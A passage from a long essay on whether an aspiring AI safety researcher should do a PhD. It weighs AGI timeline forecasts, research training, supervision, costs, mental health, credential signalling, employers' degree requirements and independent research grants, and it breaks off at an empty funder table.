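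The full table also shows how the best plan changes with the forecast. If the two later dates keep their relative odds, the PhD is best when the chance of AGI in four years is below a third, the flexible plan is best from there to about 54%, and the short-timeline plan is best above that. Under Kidd's procedure, the person would switch to the short-timeline plan at 37%.

The values matter just as much, and the hardest to estimate is how much a plan for short timelines is worth if AGI comes late. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones, while work aimed at longer timelines transfers less well to short ones. The commenter gave full automation of AI R&D a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and thought most people should focus on short timelines. If the short-timeline plan in the example were worth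 5 and 4 at the later dates instead of 3 and 2, its expected value would be 6.75, making it the best of the three. Forethought agrees that direct work for short timelines helps to build a research community that can turn to other problems later, but adds that people sometimes lose something by putting off the work that long timelines require.

Several readers of Kidd's post doubted that people would fill in the numbers well. One had often heard aspiring researchers say they were choosing a PhD because they would have almost no impact if timelines were short. This reader thought they underestimated what they could do in that case, particularly outside research, in governance or public outreach. If so, the table's 10 for the short-timeline plan is too low for many people who would rather study. Another reader said that one researcher in a field of 300 seems more useful than one in a field of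 1,500, and wanted people to include the field's growth in their estimates.

Kidd warned against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan one already prefers. He also asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his procedure. One reader replied that if everyone then did a PhD, the community would produce less research in the meantime and other machine learning researchers would have less of it to engage with, though the community might also produce less poor research.

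### Planning for more than one date

Todd argued in 2023 for giving short timelines more weight, but his advice in May 2026 was more even-handed. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI R&D within one to four years, progress accelerates sharply, and powerful general-purpose AI follows from around 2028. In the middle one, automation comes in the early 2030s but doesn't speed up progress as much by itself. Companies then have to build many more chips, which takes three to ten years, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of the 2030s. In the slowest, which Todd thought increasingly unlikely, computing power becomes too expensive to keep increasing, and progress stalls until someone finds a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for more.

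Todd advised people to ask in which years they can do the most good, rather than when AGI will arrive. For someone focused on AI, these are probably the years just before and after AGI, but if change is slow, there could be important work for another ten or fifteen years. He therefore thought everyone should plan at least five to ten years ahead, even though he took the fastest scenario seriously.

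Training can still be worthwhile over such a period. Todd's example was a year of training that makes a person 20% more productive, which he said would make up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. If they produce nothing during that year, making up the loss takes five further years, so someone with a horizon of exactly five years would produce slightly less than they would have without the training. A retraining year that includes some useful work does better. A five-year PhD with no useful output has to double the student's productivity to break even over ten years, and it can't break even over five.

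Ord is more willing to defend long projects. In the July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepted that the risk of AI overtaking a five-year project could reduce its value by as much as half, but thought this hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve ten or a hundred times as much as the alternative. Few doctorates offer that large an advantage. His examples were mostly people who can found an organisation or a research field, or who have a rare chance to become influential in government.

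He also warned against treating uncertainty as permission to choose the most convenient timeline. He compared the situation to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor can't just assume ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Students can easily make the mistake of picking a late forecast because they want to do a PhD anyway, or an early one because they are tired of university.

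Ord thought that governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeline, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do. On this view, a PhD can be a sensible choice even for someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive too early for it to be useful, provided it suits them unusually well and enough other people are working on short timelines. In *Broad Timelines* he wrote that the people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against early AI and might even be betting on it. If so, one more person preparing for the 2030s adds more than the probabilities alone would suggest.

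Fear of looking foolish can turn people away from planning for short timelines or for long ones. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it kept people from working on scenarios where AI arrives early, because they would probably spend twenty years on something that looked pointless afterwards. By 2026 Ord was worried about people who avoid five-year projects because they imagine how they would feel if AI made the project obsolete. He argued that their regret would be real but wouldn't show that they had made the wrong decision.

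In 2023, when he turned 29, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, decided to act as if he had four years before AI had advanced enough to change what he should be working on, and three more before it transformed the world beyond recognition. He called these periods the midgame and the endgame. The endgame would begin when AI companies saw themselves as building models that would soon be transformative. His median estimate for the midgame was longer than four years, but he expected the endgame to last about three.

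Shlegeris compared the year ahead to the first year of an American undergraduate degree, in which each month is about 2% of the degree. He planned to put around 70% of his effort into his current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and to spend a little time preparing for the endgame. He had felt rushed and exhausted for much of the previous year and guessed that this had made him less productive.

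More than three of Shlegeris's four years have now passed. Going by Hassabis's and Clark's forecasts, the endgame as he defined it has begun or is close. His deliberately short estimate has so far fitted events better than the longer midgame he thought more likely. It also left him enough time to benefit from what he learned, which a one- or two-year plan would not have done. On that timeline, the midgame would end just before the graduate starts a doctorate in September 2027, and the endgame would end in 2030, about three years before graduation.

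## What does a PhD give, and what does it cost the student?

A PhD makes up for its delay only if it makes the student a much better researcher. Adam Gleave argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that it often can. Gleave did his own PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, so he knows research training as both a student and an employer.

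### How research taste develops

Gleave argues that AI safety is short of research leads who can come up with a convincing new agenda. They need programming or mathematical ability, but they are distinguished by research taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. He concedes that more research leads would add little if current approaches to safety are nearly sufficient and mostly need people to implement them.

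Gleave thinks that simply setting out to be an "ideas person" rarely works. People acquire research taste by trying many ideas and seeing which fail, which is slow because testing one idea can easily take six months. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one every week could get about 250 verdicts in five years, compared with ten results for someone who learns only from finished projects. The real advantage is smaller than 25 to 1, because few students have a new idea every week and a mentor's opinion is weaker evidence than an experiment. The student could also pick up the mentor's blind spots. Gleave advises students to learn the reasoning behind each verdict, and to do the same with other professors, postdocs and senior students. Students will eventually disagree with their supervisor on some things, which he takes as a sign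 that they are becoming research leads.

A PhD also gives the student time to use this judgement. Gleave describes three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding and, under a hands-off supervisor, an almost free choice of topic. He thinks this is enough time to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas, though he admits that many students spend it on safe, incremental work.

He suggests starting with other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety, under someone who has time to give detailed feedback, such as a junior professor or a postdoc. Meanwhile, the student keeps a list of ideas and turns the best into one- or two-page proposals. Safety researchers can comment on whether a result would matter, and other AI researchers can comment on whether the project is likely to work. After a year or two, the student moves on to these projects and gradually tries to build a research agenda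 from them.

Gleave does not recommend a PhD to most people in AI safety. Someone who wants to become very good at running experiments will learn faster as a research engineer on a strong team, and a doctorate has limited use in communications, operations or project management. He recommends a PhD for future research leads because he thinks they learn less in company jobs, where managers often choose the projects, and in safety non-profits, where many of the staff are junior. By his rule of thumb about timelines, even a future lead who accepts Clark's or Hassabis's forecast should probably not do a PhD.

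Some commenters on the post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan thought it underrated jobs. One thought five years as a research engineer was at least as good for research skills as most PhDs. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine learning papers with little guidance. This commenter had spent a lot of time there on research of their own choosing, with direct mentoring from a manager and advice from many colleagues, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case.

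A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience doubted that students get much practice in judging research, and estimated that they spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. That is under 100 hours in a five-year degree of 2,000 hours a year. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which comes to about 130 hours over the same period. Students spend most of the degree carrying out projects, so its value depends heavily on whether those projects are useful in themselves or at least produce results the student can learn from.

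### Whether the research matters for safety

Gleave acknowledges that a PhD teaches students to predict whether an idea will work but does very little to help them judge whether a successful result would make AI safer. Students in a group that cares about safety can learn this from their colleagues. Others have to learn it from workshops, internships, or time at shared offices for safety researchers, which are mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Lawsen also warned that students may not get to work on anything relevant to alignment, and thought a PhD taken purely to build skills looks worse when timelines are very short.

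Jan Wehner, the former doctoral student in Germany who wrote *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, thinks academics learn later than people inside AI companies about new safety problems and about the evidence that would convince decision-makers. He holds this view despite having had some academic success himself. IAPS's *Jan Wehner*, a staff profile from the research institute where he now works, lists publications from his PhD at NeurIPS and EMNLP, two major conferences.

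He also offers the counterargument that fundamental research is not supposed to be useful straight away, because it supplies the building blocks for later breakthroughs. This is a good defence of academic work if AGI is decades away. If it is five years away, somebody has to find the result, develop it and get a company to adopt it in that time, and students who have no contact with the companies are badly placed to help get it adopted.

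Academic incentives can also pull students away from useful work. According to Wehner, many academics first ask whether a new idea would make a popular, publishable paper, because they need publications to win grants and grants to keep working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher in a reply to Gleave, saying that many PhDs teach bad methods and writing that obscures instead of explaining, encourage possessiveness about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud.

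Gleave agreed with much of this but thinks incentives are bad in most places. In a comment on *How to PhD*, a post by a graduate student at MIT who works on biological risks, he described an investment firm that paid each group according to its profit divided by the risk of its strategies. The firm measured each group's risk separately, so groups swapped strategies. Each group then looked safer and earned more, while the firm as a whole held the same investments. If a business that can measure its profit daily gets incentives this wrong, he argued, nobody should expect a perfect system for research whose value may take years to show.

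He found the formal requirements of a doctorate fairly reasonable by comparison. After several years, the student has to persuade a few experts, whom students can often choose themselves, that the work deserves a degree. This allows unusual projects but also idleness. He conceded that the system is bad for some valuable work, such as research that falls between disciplines or explains existing results more clearly.

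These pressures are stronger in some fields than in others. The MIT student was thinking mainly of biology, where a paper in a journal such as *Nature* matters a great deal. Machine learning researchers can also build a reputation through a widely read preprint or work on an open-source library, which makes it easier for a safety student to do useful work without giving up on an academic career.

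### How much depends on the supervisor

Habryka concluded that if the only available supervisor does not do clear and honest research, almost any other job would prepare someone better for a research career. Gleave agreed that applicants should avoid groups that ignore fraud or put publication above everything else, and that they should question a supervisor's students closely before accepting an offer. But he had seen plenty of people with flawed supervisors become good researchers. They also learned from classes, lab mates, postdocs and the reviewers of their papers.

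He added that a PhD drills basic experimental habits into students even when the supervisor is not outstanding. They learn to include a baseline, meaning a simpler or existing method to compare against, and to repeat an experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. They also learn to report confidence intervals, which show how much a result might vary by chance. These habits matter because a single run can mislead. If a new training method scores three points higher than the old one in one run, but runs of the same method often differ by four points, the experiment has not shown an improvement.

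Gleave often finds these steps missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close guidance from an experienced researcher. A good mentor outside a PhD can evidently teach the same habits, which weakens the case for the degree, and learning them takes far less than five years. The habits are a good reason to find an experienced mentor, but only a minor reason to choose a PhD over a job that provides good mentorship.

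Wehner thinks a PhD may be a poor place to learn. Students often work alone and may meet their supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their topic. It can take a year or more to find out whether anyone will publish or use the work. He says people usually get more frequent feedback in a company or non-profit. But a weekly meeting is still more than Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week. Gleave is also referring to opinions on new ideas, which a mentor can give in minutes, while Wehner is referring to final outcomes, which are slow in any job with long research projects. They agree that the quality of the mentor matters most.

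Good supervisors for safety topics may be getting harder to find. One commenter argued that only academia can train good researchers in large numbers, but said that many of the academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry. Another was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. A student who starts in 2027 has reason to ask whether the supervisor expects to stay until the end of the degree.

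Students' freedom to choose their research varies as much as their mentoring does. Some join a project that the professor has already promised to a funder, and others have a supervisor who rejects most of their ideas. Wehner points out that such positions lack the freedom he sees as the most attractive feature of a PhD. They also undermine Gleave's argument, because a student who never chooses a project gets little practice in choosing well. Gleave suggests that applicants find out how good a supervisor is at research and mentoring, how interested that person is in safety, and how freely students can choose their projects.

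### Computing power and access to models

Universities have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. Their students can send questions to the most advanced closed models and study the answers, but they cannot normally examine the models' internal calculations or repeat their training. This rules out some of the work most closely tied to the newest systems.

Wehner listed several areas where the disadvantage is smaller. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, can often use small models. Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and building benchmarks to measure what models can do don't require training a new model. Theoretical work may need no large experiments. He also thought academic groups could afford to run frontier models or give them a small amount of extra training.

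Students who test a new training method on a small model still need someone with a larger budget to adopt it. Their contribution therefore depends on industry contacts as well as the quality of the research.

These limits affect the break-even multiplier in two ways. They reduce the useful work a student does during the degree, but only in topics that require large-scale training. They may also reduce what the student learns, because someone who has never worked with frontier systems may misjudge which safety problems will arise in them. An internship at a company can help with both problems, and so can choosing a topic that suits the university's equipment.

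### Getting in and living on a stipend

80,000 Hours wrote in its 2023 *AI safety technical research career review* that anyone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD would be on track to become a research lead. Gleave was one of the article's reviewers, so its agreement with his own post is not independent support. The advice also applied to very few people. One of Gleave's commenters objected that the best programmes are so competitive that applicants may have to devote their whole undergraduate degree to research, and that it is hard to move to a better programme after graduating. Applicants give up that time before the PhD starts, whether or not they get a place.

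The California Tech's *The Myths of Graduate School* (2026) describes graduate admission rates as "notoriously low" and argues that the vast majority of doctoral students cannot get tenure-track posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Caltech's doctoral programme in computation and neural systems produced 43 graduates from 2015 to 2023, but the institute had hired no assistant professor in the discipline since 2015. These figures do not measure graduates' chances of becoming professors, since they can find posts at other universities. They do suggest that a student should want the research training for its own sake or for a job outside academia.

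Applicants who cannot get into a top department may still have reasonable options. Wehner thinks places in middle- to upper-ranked programmes are often easier to get than jobs at AI safety organisations or leading companies. He adds that a safety-minded student may add a person to the field by taking a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety. A safety organisation that turns down one applicant, by contrast, will usually hire another who cares about the same problems. This argument makes an ordinary PhD look better than a comparison of training alone would, but only if the student works on safety during or after the degree.

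The financial cost is easier to predict. American doctoral stipends are commonly $20,000 to $40,000 a year. Large technology companies may pay new AI research scientists around ten times as much, but many of those hires already have a doctorate, so their salary is the wrong comparison for a new graduate. A graduate who takes a $35,000 stipend instead of a $100,000 salary in an ordinary technical job would give up about $370,000 before tax over 5.7 years, the median length of an American PhD.

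Gleave points out that a stipend feels like a raise to someone coming straight from an undergraduate degree and like a huge pay cut to someone from industry. He advises people who take a job first to keep to a strict budget, so that they can still bear to go back. He lived comfortably on his own stipend, but he also had savings. The stipend is low but secure, and that security is worth most to people who would otherwise have to apply for a new grant every few months. Wehner notes that people who need a visa may also find it easier to arrange several years of stable employment through a university than elsewhere.

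### Mental health

Both men accept that doctoral students often have poor mental health. Wehner was unhappy during his PhD and saw the same in others around him. He describes months of lonely work with no encouragement, papers rejected for foolish reasons, and projects that lose their value when another group publishes first. A commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues wrote that PhD students very commonly advise others against doing a PhD, and preferred to look for another way to become a research lead to avoid becoming depressed.

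Surveys are a poor guide to how common such problems are, because people who are struggling may be more likely to respond. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju et al., 2024) used Swedish health records instead. It found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, less than a third of the rate earlier surveys suggested. The records leave out people who never seek treatment, so the true rate is probably higher.

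The students were still in worse health than peers who had not gone on to graduate study. The researchers compared how each group's health changed over time, to separate the effect of the PhD from differences that existed before enrolment, such as a greater tendency to depression among people who choose one. They attributed at least 80% of the gap to the time spent in the programme. This is much stronger evidence than testimony, but Swedish universities usually employ doctoral students on a salary, and students elsewhere may have less security.

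The Swedish study can show that a PhD is harder on people than ordinary work, but not that it is harder than independent research. Its comparison group was people outside graduate study, most of whom were presumably not doing open-ended research. Gleave thinks many of the drawbacks people blame on the PhD come with learning to lead research anywhere, because the work is uncertain and feedback is slow. In his experience, independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may fare just as badly, while people in more structured jobs often do better.

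Gleave advises people at high risk of mental illness to choose a programme and supervisor with particular care and to seriously consider alternatives. He suggests that anyone unsure first try research at a university, through a thesis or a short assistantship, and talk to students in the groups they might join. Wehner warns that enjoying a master's thesis is only limited evidence about a PhD, which lasts much longer and often involves a different supervisor and topic.

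### Would they have done as well anyway?

In *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, a doctoral researcher names two main benefits. Spending thousands of hours on one topic made it easier for the researcher to get into new ones, and working alone made it more comfortable to think about a problem when nobody could help. Both are useful to a future research lead. But people also learn a great deal in several years of any demanding job, and nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out without the degree.

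No known study compares the later safety research of similar people with and without a PhD. Simply comparing the two groups could easily mislead, because universities choose applicants who already show promise. Gleave described students who had done well despite flawed supervisors, but conceded that the admission process might explain much of their success.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with PhDs are twice as productive as people without them, but would have been 1.5 times as productive even if they had never enrolled. The degree itself then makes them only a third more productive. A student who is half as productive during a five-year PhD as on the direct path, and who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI with a median of five years, would need the degree to make them 50% more productive afterwards to break even. Simply comparing people with and without PhDs would therefore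 favour enrolling, even though the student could expect to accomplish less by doing so.

Selection can also make a PhD look less useful than it is. If AI companies hire some of the most able graduates before they start a doctorate, the group without PhDs will look stronger. A fairer study would follow and compare applicants who only just got into a programme and those who only just missed, since the two groups should have been about equally promising beforehand. It would still need a way to measure the value of their safety research, and it would take years.

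The graduate with an offer for September 2027 has to decide without such a study, but can find out a good deal about the PhD on offer. Gleave advises applying for several kinds of post at once, because he expects the best option on one path to be far better than a typical option on another. He thinks a PhD is the best default for future research leads, but he would probably choose an engineering job at a leading safety non-profit over a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

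## Who still asks for a PhD?

A PhD can help someone get a job even if it taught them nothing, because employers may take it as evidence of ability that they cannot observe directly. Economists call this signalling. Michael Spence set out the argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

### How a degree works as a signal

In a version of Spence's example, strong researchers do work worth 2 units over a career and weak ones do work worth 1, but an employer cannot tell them apart. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a PhD and 1 to everyone else. The time and effort a PhD takes are equivalent to losing 1.5 units for a weak researcher but only 0.75 for a strong one, who finds it easier. A weak researcher would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by taking the degree, less than the 1 available without it, and so does not enrol. A strong researcher would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so does enrol. Everyone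 with a PhD is therefore strong, as the employer assumed, even though the degree has not improved anyone's work.

A PhD loses its value as a signal once employers can judge the work directly. Suppose the employer also reads applicants' code and papers, and recognises a strong researcher without a PhD with probability q. Skipping the degree is then worth 1 + q on average to a strong researcher, so the PhD is the better choice only if q is below a quarter. With these numbers, a strong researcher does better to skip the degree even if the employer fails to recognise 70% of strong applicants without one.

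Applicants for technical safety jobs can show code, papers and references, often to people who do similar research. A PhD should therefore matter least on technical teams and most when the person deciding, such as a recruiter or a government official, cannot judge technical work.

As a signal, a PhD is also worth less to someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI than to someone who wants a higher salary. If the PhD only gets its holder hired over an equally good applicant, AI safety gains nothing from it.

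### What the AI companies ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all advertised safety research posts in 2026 for which people without a PhD could apply. On its careers page as of November, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic advised applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés. In July, its stated minimum for full-time posts was a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". There are exceptions, such as one job training large models, for which Anthropic listed an "Advanced degree (MS or PhD)".

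OpenAI's wording varies by team. In *Researcher, Alignment*, a job advertisement from November 2026, the company looks for a "PhD or equivalent experience in research". In August, it wanted a "Ph.D. or other degree" for a post on reducing the risks of its most advanced models. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post advertised in June, it called a PhD, master's or equivalent experience "nice to have but not required", but wanted at least four years of work in a field such as security research.

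OpenAI named no degree in its September job ad, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and told applicants that they needed no background in safety. The salary starts at $380,000, compared with $295,000 for the alignment post, so it is hardly a junior role. OpenAI also lists all these qualifications as things that might help a person thrive in the job, so even the strictest of them is a preference.

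Google DeepMind used to be stricter. In 2022 it required a PhD for research scientists but not for research engineers, according to the career guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. In 2024 people in the field still said that DeepMind was the only large AI company to require one, though some had heard it was relaxing the rule. By April of that year it was already willing to accept "equivalent practical experience" for at least one safety post, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*.

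Google DeepMind's minimum qualification now depends on the post. In May 2026 the company asked for a PhD or equivalent practical experience from research scientists working on the safety of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026), from June, set the same minimum, plus six years of experience and at least one scientific publication. But Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), from July, requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. So does Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), from June, even though it is also a research scientist post.

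A post with a low degree requirement can still be hard to get. For the loss-of-control job, DeepMind also requires experience in frontier AI research and development and in the risks of frontier models. Someone who has just finished a PhD and has never worked at an AI company exceeds the degree requirement but lacks the required experience.

Google DeepMind does require a doctorate in some other fields. Its listing for *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films* requires a PhD in physics, materials science, electrical engineering or a related field, with no alternative. This fits the signalling argument, because skill with laboratory equipment is harder to inspect than code, but it may only mean that people usually learn these techniques during a doctorate.

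A PhD may help an applicant get past the résumé screen even at a company that doesn't require one. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven" and says it tests applicants' skills, for example through coding interviews or take-home projects. But its recruiting team reads the résumés first, and recruiters are less able than researchers to tell a good paper from a weak one. A PhD from a well-known department probably helps most at this stage, though a recommendation from someone on the team may help just as much.

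### Governments, universities and policy organisations

When hiring, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, relies heavily on work it can inspect. In its listing for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a June 2026 deadline, it named no degree but wanted a record of high-quality work, which could consist of blog posts. Its listing for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a September deadline, also named no degree, although the job calls for expertise in computational biology. Applicants do a take-home test and discuss it with one of the institute's experts.

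The firm requirement for the biology post is security clearance, which even an excellent thesis cannot replace. Applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and the higher level of clearance they also need typically requires around ten years of residence.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advertised in February 2026 for a computer scientist to develop technical guidelines, with a bachelor's degree as the basic requirement. For a post testing AI models used in biology, the basic requirement was experience related to information technology, which could be unpaid. CAISI reads only the first two pages of a résumé, which leaves little room for a long list of publications.

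In Brussels, the European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 contract jobs during 2027 in its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The grade for its technology specialists normally requires a university degree of at least three years, not a doctorate. EU Careers (2026) lists a Commission legal post that requires at least a bachelor's degree with three years of relevant experience or a master's with two.

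The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, falls between a government body and a university. It described a PhD as "desirable but not essential" for a research engineer in AI security, but wanted a PhD or equivalent experience for a senior data scientist working on national security. Universities are the clearest case, because someone who wants to become a professor, with doctoral students and a research group, needs the degree.

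Many policy employers cannot judge a machine learning paper, so if the signalling argument is right, they should rely on credentials more than technical teams do. This seems partly true, but they often want a different credential. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, notes that some government posts may require a policy or law degree, and some require citizenship or clearance. The review found surprisingly little recent public information about what governance organisations need, so any general claim about them is uncertain.

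In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, a few of them in governance. They said the most important gap among governance candidates was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. They might learn this from an internship in a legislator's office, but they won't learn it from a computer science PhD.

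### Who works on the teams

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, according to its careers page, so a company can employ many people with doctorates without requiring one. The figure covers all technical staff, not only those working on safety, and there is no known count of how many safety researchers have a doctorate.

It is also weak evidence of an applicant's chances, because these depend on who applies. Suppose half of the people a company hires have PhDs. If only 20% of applicants have one, an applicant with a PhD is four times as likely to get a job as an applicant without. If half of applicants have one, the chances are equal, and if 70% do, applicants without a PhD are more than twice as likely to get a job. Anthropic has not published what share of its applicants have PhDs. Even a fourfold advantage could arise because people who were already stronger candidates are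 more likely to do PhDs.

Doctorates seem to be more common among research leads. The 2022 guide reports that most people who chose and led empirical safety projects had a PhD, even where employers did not ask for one. Like Gleave, the guide attributes this to the research training. It also says that at least ten research leads without a PhD clearly deserved funding, though some of them might have done better work five years later if they had taken the degree.

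*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, sorts researchers into three types, based on 31 interviews by MATS with senior people in the field. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" join theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. "Amplifiers" know enough about research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

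Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, and so did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with ten to thirty staff gave priority to amplifiers, who mostly learn their skills in ordinary jobs. Few organisations wanted more connectors, partly because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea. One reader objected that asking organisations whether they want connectors is like asking a company how many chief executives it needs. Connectors may be most useful in organisations that have not been founded yet.

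The types also differ in how easily an employer can recognise them. yams and colleagues suggest comparing iterators who have spent equally long in academia by counting their papers or code contributions, provided the quality is similar. A timed programming test also helps, and a degree adds little to such evidence. Connectors are much harder to spot, so a signal such as a degree should be worth more to them. But the method interviewees most widely trusted was to have several experts talk with the person at length, usually over some weeks, rather than look at their degree.

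MATS's later interviews point to the same preference for direct knowledge of a person. Senior researchers have little time to supervise, so organisations want people who can soon work alone, and they fear hiring the wrong ones. Having worked with a candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague who had, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly worthless because, as one organisation put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

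A PhD's value as a signal therefore depends partly on the supervisor. A student whose supervisor is known to safety organisations can get a reference those organisations trust, while a student at an equally famous university whose supervisor is unknown to them may not. A fellowship with a well-known mentor can provide the same kind of reference much sooner. MATS runs such a fellowship, so it benefits if employers value mentors' references, but the finding is plausible because a colleague who has watched someone work for months knows things about them that a résumé doesn't show.

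Employers may increasingly want the kind of people a PhD is meant to produce. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. In 2024 the interviewees did not agree on what the field would need later. Neither set of interviews shows whether employers' forecasts are accurate, and a student who starts a PhD in 2027 will graduate long after the two-year forecast has proved right or wrong.

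### What the credential brings besides a job

Promotion could depend on a PhD more than hiring does. DeepMind's requirements partly support this, since it asks for a doctorate or equivalent for its senior staff post but only a bachelor's degree for some others. However, it also asks for a doctorate for some research scientists who aren't senior staff, and it accepts experience instead at every level. Job titles matter less at Anthropic, where engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors of papers. The company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence afterwards.

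A doctorate may also help someone who advises governments. An official who hears two technical experts disagree about whether a model is safe cannot repeat their experiments, and may give more weight to the one with a PhD. Spence's argument applies best in this situation, but there seems to be no good measurement of the size of this effect in AI policy. Officials can also judge an expert by their employer, a colleague's recommendation or how clearly they explain the problem.

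For foreigners, the right to work that comes with a PhD may matter more than the title. The United States has long let foreign science and engineering graduates work there for up to three years after a degree, but a master's also qualifies. Britain lets PhD graduates stay for three years. Most other graduates will get eighteen months instead of two years if they apply from January 2027. A four-year British doctorate also provides four of the five years of residence that the AI Security Institute normally expects for the first level of clearance.

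These benefits are uncertain for someone who has not yet enrolled, because governments can change the rules before the student graduates. The graduate with an offer for September 2027 would depend on the rules in force in 2033. A job can be a quicker way into the country. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles, though it cannot do so in every case.

### Finishing the degree or getting in

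A student who leaves a PhD after three years loses most of its value as a signal if employers care about the finished degree, but keeps most of it if they care about admission to a good programme or the resulting papers and references.

Getting into a good programme takes evidence that employers can also check. The 2022 guide estimated that a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning PhD required roughly one first-author workshop paper and one third-author paper at a major conference. The graduate with an offer can show such papers to a safety team now. The offer adds an admissions committee's judgement, which is most useful with people who cannot assess the papers.

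The signal from a PhD grows during the degree, with each good paper and as the supervisor gets to know the student, whether or not the student hands in a thesis. Employers who accept "equivalent experience" do not say whether three years of an unfinished PhD count, but research that led to good papers is hard to dismiss. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview and got the job. Chris Olah, a well-known interpretability researcher, has no undergraduate degree and began by doing machine learning research independently. These examples show that employers will hire people without a PhD, but not how often, because advisers tell the stories that ended well.

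An employer may also suspect that a student who left a PhD early could not do the work. This suspicion is weaker in fields where companies hire good students before they finish, and a strong reference from the supervisor can remove it.

The finished degree matters most for professorships, for Britain's three-year permission to stay and for the few jobs that accept no substitute. An unfinished PhD is worth little for these goals. For someone who wants to join a technical safety team, two or three good papers will probably signal most of what the degree can, perhaps years before graduation.

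## How well does independent research work as a path?

Independent research can look like the quickest way into AI safety because someone can write a good paper without waiting for an admissions cycle or passing an interview. But independent researchers don't get the money, advice and deadlines that a university or employer would provide.

### A year on grants

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) is a widely shared guide to this path. Wentworth studies alignment and the theory of agency, roughly what it means for a system to pursue goals. He was 29 when he wrote it and expected to earn about $90,000 that year, well above a doctoral stipend. He called the work self-employment because the researcher alone decides what to work on and how to be useful.

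Independent researchers start work before their first grant. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few different things, and received his first grant a year later. He guessed that someone with his background who already knew the goal would need only a few months to read, choose a strategy and publish some posts about it. Each application then took him about a day. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), then the main funder of independent researchers, told him that successful applicants usually have an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the fund's managers trust, or online writing that shows they understand the problem. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on their online writing.

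The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, a fictionalised list of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes an application for a six-month stipend for independent research. If a funder takes two months to decide whether to renew such a grant, the researcher has to reapply with only four months of work to show.

Many independent researchers publish on forums such as LessWrong instead of at conferences. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, suggested in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Forum posts appear at once, but experienced researchers ignore most of them, so Wentworth advises writing to people directly to ask for comments. Gleave and colleagues point out that conference papers also reach machine learning researchers who never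 read LessWrong.

### Who pays individuals now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where anyone can post a project and ask for money, lists the main funders as of 1 November. BlueDot, the training organisation, has become one of the busiest. It gives small sums through BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* and larger ones through BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. These are the main sources open to individuals:

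| Funder | Grant size | Time to decide | Volume so far |
|---|---|---|---|
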